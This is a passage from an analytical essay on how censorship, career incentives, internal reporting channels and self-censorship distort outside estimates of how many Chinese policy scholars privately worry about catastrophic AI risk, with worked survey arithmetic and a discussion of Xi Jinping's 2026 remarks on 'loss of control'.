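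The evidence of access to officials is better. Scientists met senior officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also met the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo. The official summary mentions balancing development with *anquan*, but Concordia AI notes that it doesn't specify which risks they discussed. Two of the Shanghai signers were from CAICT, a ministry think tank, which also suggests access.

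These lists are therefore most useful for questions about influence. A foreign diplomat who wants to discuss red lines with China can learn from them that several people with access to the leadership have already endorsed the idea, and in what words. The lists don't show how common the concern is, because the same 11 people could have signed whether nearly everyone in the profession shared Xue's worries or hardly anyone outside his circle did.

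## How do limits on public speech distort the evidence?

Scholars gave every signature, article and survey answer considered so far knowing that an editor, an employer or an official might see it. People sometimes misstate their private views in public because they expect a reward or a penalty, a behavior political scientists call preference falsification. Nobody appears to have measured how often Chinese policy scholars do this when they write about AI. But good research on the pressures they work under suggests that a count of public statements could either understate or overstate how many of them are privately concerned about catastrophic risk.

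### Guidance, editors and careers

In 2013 the Communist Party circulated Document No. 9, which warned against "mistaken views and ideas" in lectures, seminars and university classrooms. According to Decoding China's *Academic Freedom*, the Party had been tightening its control since the late 2000s, and in 2019 Fudan University deleted a rare commitment to "freedom of thought" from its charter.

Editors also apply their own controls. *Academic Censorship in China* explains that the state owns or controls most Chinese academic publishers, which are the first to screen manuscripts for politically sensitive material. Anyone who studies journals sees only the articles that passed this screening. If an editor rejects an alarming article about AI, a reader of the journals can't distinguish its author from a scholar who never considered the subject.

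These controls probably affect some warnings about AI much more than others. A law professor who writes that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone isn't questioning the Party's right to rule, but one who writes that a state laboratory is reckless, or that nobody could restrain a government armed with such a machine, comes much closer. Chinese journals may therefore be a better guide to how many scholars fear AI than to how many fear what their own government might do with it.

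Funding also affects what scholars study. The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping's Ideologization of the Chinese Academy* (2024) reports that between 2011 and 2019 the National Social Science Foundation doubled its project grants for socialism and Marxism, and tripled those for Party history and Party building. This shows a change in topics, not necessarily in beliefs. *Political Pressure and the Direction of Research* describes a more direct test for pressure, using publications and leadership changes in Chinese social science departments since 1990 to see whether academics move their research towards that of their leaders, whom the Party typically appoints. Nobody seems to have tried this with research on AI risk.

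Times Higher Education's *Chinese academics promote dissent despite crackdown* covers a study in which academics talk about their jobs. The study describes professors with mortgages and children who "cannot afford to rock the boat". But it also found people who used their strong support for the party-state to put more progressive ideas to policymakers, such as the need for more international cooperation. So when an article on AI risk opens by praising Xi Jinping's initiatives, the praise could be routine flattery or a careful way to present a serious worry.

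What teachers say isn't private, even in a lecture hall. Jiang (not the Jiang who counted articles on AI ethics) describes how the Party uses student informants to keep ideological control over teachers.

Think tanks have supervisors too. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, explains that since 2017 every non-official think tank has needed a sponsoring body to review its research, seminars, staff and foreign exchanges. A think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its legal registration. University think tanks answer to the university's Party committee, which can veto their activities. MERICS adds that hundreds of smaller think tanks working on technical or narrow issues operate relatively freely. Some AI safety work may benefit from this freedom if it looks technical.

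Scholars also need approval to meet foreigners or travel abroad, and MERICS found that approval had become harder to get. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* says China already restricted travel by senior researchers at public educational institutions. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that agencies had begun to apply similar rules to leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Foreign analysts who meet Chinese experts in Geneva or Washington are therefore meeting people who had permission to travel.

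### Reports that only officials read

Some of what Chinese scholars write about AI goes into 内参 (*neican*), or internal reference reports. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* describes these as advisory papers written only for leaders and sent to them through direct channels rather than up through the bureaucracy.

*Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao, 2022) found that writing reports for the government had become a normal part of academic life in China. Universities submitted 8,166 research and consultative reports to government agencies in 2011 and 25,805 in 2019. Agencies accepted 11,539 of the 2019 reports. These figures cover every subject and stop before ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how many reports concern AI, let alone catastrophic AI risk.

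Some institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan for a report that receives a written comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. The average academic earned between 90,000 and 120,000 yuan in 2018. Such a comment also counts toward promotion roughly as much as a paper in a leading international social science journal. A scholar with something important to tell the government about AI therefore has good reason to put it in a report that foreign analysts will never see.

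Zhao writes that the Party expects franker discussion in these reports and tolerates more criticism, partly because they are classified. An author whose report annoys a leader is unlikely to face anything worse than being ignored. But one scholar said that local officials could be irritated if a report exposed their problems to the central government, and might suggest leaving certain issues alone.

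The classified reports are not a reliable record of what scholars really think, though, because leaders accept only topics that they favour and consider practical and urgent. A warning about AI-enabled attacks on the power grid next year would meet those criteria much better than a warning about human extinction in 2060. Zhao concludes that more and more academics are adjusting their focus to the thinking of Party leaders. Outsiders who read every internal report on AI would learn a lot about what scholars expect leaders to care about, and somewhat less about what worries the scholars.

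### How hidden and feigned concern change a count

Suppose a perfect survey found that 60 per cent of Chinese policy scholars said they were concerned about an AI catastrophe. Some of the others might have hidden their worry because it can sound like opposition to national development, and some of the 60 per cent might have been unworried but professed concern because leaders had begun to do so.

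Let *t* be the share of scholars who are actually worried, *h* the fraction of worried scholars who hide it, and *f* the fraction of unworried scholars who say they are worried. The total share who say they are worried is then *t*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *t*)*f*. If that share is 0.6, then *t* = (0.6 − *f*)/(1 − *h* − *f*).

| Worried scholars who hide it | Unworried scholars who feign it | True share worried |
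|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% |
| One in five | None | 75% |
| None | One in five | 50% |
| One in five | One in five | 67% |

Modest amounts of dishonesty thus account for the difference between barely half of the profession and three-quarters of it. Even if worried scholars hide their views at the same rate as unworried ones feign concern, the two errors don't cancel out, because there are more worried scholars in this example.

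Limits on public speech may distort trends even more. Suppose that half of scholars are worried and none ever changes their mind. At first, a fifth of the worried keep quiet and nobody pretends to be worried, so 40 per cent express concern. Then a leader mentions the danger. All of the worried speak up, a fifth of the unworried claim to be worried too, and the share expressing concern rises to 60 per cent. An analyst who saw this rise of 20 percentage points might well conclude that Chinese experts were becoming more worried.

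These fractions are invented. CLAI's surveys were anonymous, which should have reduced both kinds of error, but in signed articles the fractions could be much higher than a fifth.

### What did Xi mean by "loss of control"?

Xi did mention the danger in July 2026, in a speech to an international audience at the World AI Conference. In the closing paragraphs of the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he said that "we" must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Earlier in the speech, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and keep AI "always under human control".

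His tone had already changed that month. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it was going wrong.

A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* who attended the conference noticed that officials and academics used "careful language on stage", which companies would then interpret for themselves.

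Xi's words on loss of control can be read in at least three ways. He may have meant AI systems that people can no longer stop, which fits his question about how to "get along with thinking machines". He may have meant criminals and terrorists using AI, since he had warned of malicious use earlier in the speech. Or he may have meant a government losing control of a fast-moving industry, since the first half of the same sentence is about making oversight "precise and effective". He may also have had no single danger in mind, since speechwriters often prefer phrases that several ministries can accept.

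Listeners at the conference understood "safety" in the sense they were used to. In the essays by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that, in practice, "safety" meant security and control of information.

*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a summary that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the same day, leaves out the sentence on loss of control but keeps "always under human control". The omission is weak evidence that officials thought the sentence unimportant, because the ministry left out the whole paragraph containing it, including a harmless remark about human wisdom.

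Whatever Xi meant by the phrase, a scholar's use of it after his speech is weaker evidence of what that scholar believes. Three days after the speech, CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) featured Yao Xu, secretary-general of Fudan's AI governance centre, in its coverage. A scholar who helps state television explain a leader's speech can hardly tell viewers that the leader's concern is unfounded, so an analyst would learn more from what that scholar wrote a year earlier.

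For this reason, earlier statements are better evidence, and many exist. Sheehan found prominent scientists and policy advisers discussing the safety of advanced AI from about 2020. For years, he writes, senior leaders had wanted AI to be "controllable", but the context suggested they meant national control of the technology, not the safety of the systems. Scientists who warned of runaway AI then weren't repeating what leaders had said.

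That defence is weaker for policy scholars, because most of their known warnings came later. Li Yan and Zhou Hui wrote about losing control of AI, or halting it, in the autumn and winter of 2025. This was before Xi's speech, but after the 2024 party decision on AI *anquan* and after Framework 2.0 had put loss of control on an official list.

Scholars can also disguise a view in approved vocabulary without changing it. *AI Safety in China #20* reports that an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai wanted existential risks from AI to count as a national security issue. The scholar may reasonably believe that extinction is a national security problem. But national security is also the category most likely to get an official's attention, so someone who cared only about extinction might have chosen the same words.

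### Elmgren's case for listening

Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote Singer and colleagues' study of CnAISDA, thinks that public statements are still informative. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he accepts that sensible people in China avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and that some prominent figures repeat messages they have been told to promote. But he argues that where the top leadership hasn't settled on a position, intellectuals have considerable freedom to comment on their own fields, so what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

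He also doubts that the warnings are staged to convince the West that China cares about safety. Most of his sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English.

Elmgren thinks some experts may talk about AI risk for prestige, to place themselves among the world's far-sighted technical thinkers. He considers this more likely when someone's interest is recent and shallow.

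One way to check for distortion is to compare what people say with what they do. Huang Tiejun, who signed the 2023 pause letter, has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development. Yet the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, hasn't produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen wants safety and capabilities to advance at the same rate, and his Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the best safety work in China. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has warned about unreliable AI for years, but he is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems. On this evidence, Zhou's concern is the easiest to believe, though Huang's goes back to 2015, long before expressing it could have helped his reputation much.

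All three are AI scientists. The test is harder to apply to policy scholars because they have no laboratory budget to redirect. An analyst could instead check whether a law professor writes about catastrophic risk in several articles or mentions it once at a conference with foreign guests.

Elmgren's main condition, that policy is still unsettled, is also becoming less true. By the end of 2026 a scholar can safely call for measures to prevent loss of control, because Xi has done so, and such calls are therefore weaker evidence of private worry than they used to be. Support for a slowdown has become stronger evidence, because it is riskier now that the foreign ministry has called a foreign proposal for one "fearmongering". For similar reasons, Zhou Hui's earlier proposal to let the cabinet suspend dangerous projects is stronger evidence of private worry than a dozen later articles that quote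 Xi.

### The objection that safety talk serves the Party

China Media Project is much more suspicious of Chinese talk about AI safety. In *How China Sees AI Safety*, it welcomes dialogue on catastrophic risks but argues that the Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. Its longer report, *Guided Intelligence*, adds that both the Chinese government and companies have tried to convince foreigners that the two sides mean the same thing by "safety", so that other countries will adopt Chinese AI.

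According to China Media Project, Framework 2.0 was the first Chinese government document to mention "catastrophic risks" from AI, and it didn't define them. An expert commentary published with it said the framework aimed to "gain international trust" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. The framework's Chinese text warns that illegal content produced by AI could threaten social stability, public safety and "ideological security", but the English text leaves out "ideological security".

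The report makes a similar point about the safety commitments that Chinese companies signed under CAICT. The companies promised rigorous testing, which looked like compliance with international standards, but the internet regulator was already drawing up such tests, partly to enforce its rules on political content. An article in The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, goes further and says that China's government defines AI safety in a way that puts the regime's security above human wellbeing.

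Much of this is convincing about official documents, but it doesn't contradict Elmgren. China Media Project itself calls it "beyond question" that influential Chinese AI scientists take the risks of superintelligence seriously. Their worries can be sincere even if the government advertises them because they are useful abroad, though the advertising does make them more visible to foreigners.

Neither argument fully fits policy scholars. Many are closer to the government than AI scientists are, and some speak abroad on its behalf. MERICS reports that Chinese think tanks must keep their messages to foreign audiences in line with official talking points. It therefore advises readers to consider a statement's intended audience, and to treat texts in foreign languages or on foreign platforms as more likely to be curated. By that rule, Zhou Hui's essay in a Chinese journal is better evidence of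 private belief than Fu Ying's remarks in Paris or Dong Ting's article in China Daily.

The rule has limits. MERICS cites Chinese experts who departed from the official line on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, including Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at CISS. It offers three explanations for such dissent. The writer may be brave, the authorities may tolerate the dissent because it is useful (perhaps by making China look more open to persuasion), or they may have arranged it. They might do either even when a text appears only in Chinese, since they also want to guide opinion at home.

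Officials seem unlikely to have commissioned most Chinese writing about AI catastrophe. Much of it is obscure, and Wang and Ma's argument for giving machines compassion would be a strange thing to commission. It is more plausible that officials tolerate such writing. If they do so because the warnings help China's image, the warnings can still be sincere, but scholars who think the danger is nonsense will find fewer editors and conference organisers interested in their views.

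### Asking without asking

Survey researchers can use a list experiment when people may not answer honestly. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group might get four harmless statements, such as "I use a chatbot every week", while the other gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones, so nobody can tell who agreed with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.5 implies that about half of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement.

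List experiments have uncovered a lot of hidden opinion in China. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments. Even that may be too high, because some respondents could have remained cautious. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression discourages about 40 per cent of citizens from joining anti-regime protests.

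In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang found that people overstated their trust in the central government, but that a majority did trust it. They found no evidence that a majority supported abolishing the presidential term limit when China did so. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* reports four list experiments on support for the regime, conducted in an online survey, and all four showed bias from self-censorship.

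People don't always exaggerate their loyalty. USC Dornsife reports that Party members were about 10 percentage points more supportive of the regime in list experiments than when asked directly. Many policy scholars are probably Party members, so their direct answers may not always lean towards the official line.

These experiments asked the general public about the Party, which is among the most sensitive subjects in China. A question about runaway AI is much less dangerous to answer, so the distortion is probably smaller, but nobody seems to have run a list experiment on it.

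The method would also be very imprecise for a group as small as China's policy scholars. Suppose each group has 100 people and the number of statements they agree with has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. An estimate of 60 per cent would be compatible with anything from 32 to 88 per cent, which includes every figure in the table of hidden and feigned concern above. Asking the same 200 people directly would give a margin of about 7 points, so the list experiment would remove a possible bias but make the estimate much less precise.

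Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 770 people in each group, or about 1,540 in all. If China had 2,000 policy scholars who write about AI, as in the earlier invented example, more than three-quarters of them would have to take part. With the 124 faculty members and researchers in Feng and He's conference survey, the margin would be about 35 points.

The method also estimates agreement with only one statement at a time, which bigger samples wouldn't change. Placing scholars on a five-step scale would therefore take several experiments, each with the same large error.

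### Private conversations

The alternative to relying on scholars' public statements is to talk to them in private. Diplomats call a meeting of experts "track 2" if no officials attend and "track 1.5" if officials attend unofficially. Chinese and foreign experts hold many such meetings on AI, usually under rules that forbid participants to attribute remarks.

MERICS found that Chinese think tankers often keep to official talking points even in closed-door exchanges, and that institutes that actively support government positions increasingly dominate these exchanges. Foreign participants interviewed for an older Hoover Institution report said track 2 dialogues had become less open and productive. Chinese participants have to consider that some of their compatriots in the room may report back.

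People who speak honestly can still be poorly informed. Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing their models openly. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that authorities were considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin suggests that the leaders hadn't heard about the plans, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restrictions were narrower than they sounded. A professor asked what "most scholars" think about AI risk may also give a sincere answer that is wrong.

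Confidential one-on-one interviews let people speak without an audience. For a study of internal reports, Zhao interviewed six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators, identifying them by pseudonyms. They described rivalries between agencies and pressure from local officials that would not have appeared in any public document. Jiang likewise interviewed ten professors in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, partly because there was little evidence about what scholars based in China experience.

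But interviewers have to find people willing to talk. Zhao began with personal connections and asked interviewees to recommend others, a method called snowball sampling. It is often the only practical way to study a secretive system, but people tend to recommend friends who share their views. An interviewer who started with someone from an AI safety conference could talk to 30 worried scholars without learning whether worry was common.

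Foreign researchers also face obstacles. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026) reports a survey of 362 China scholars in Japan, of whom 27.1 per cent had met obstacles to their research and 21.8 per cent had encountered censorship. When advising graduate students, 43.2 per cent considered political sensitivity. Some of the most useful interviews may never happen because supervisors outside China steer students towards safer subjects.

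Interviews would be most useful for measuring the distortion. A researcher could randomly choose 100 scholars who have published on AI risk and ask each in confidence whether they believe the position they published. The answers would give rough values for *h*, the fraction who hide concern, and *f*, the fraction who feign it, which anyone could use to correct a count of public statements. But the scholars with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse, and those who had feigned concern to help their careers would have little reason to admit it, so both estimates would probably be too low.
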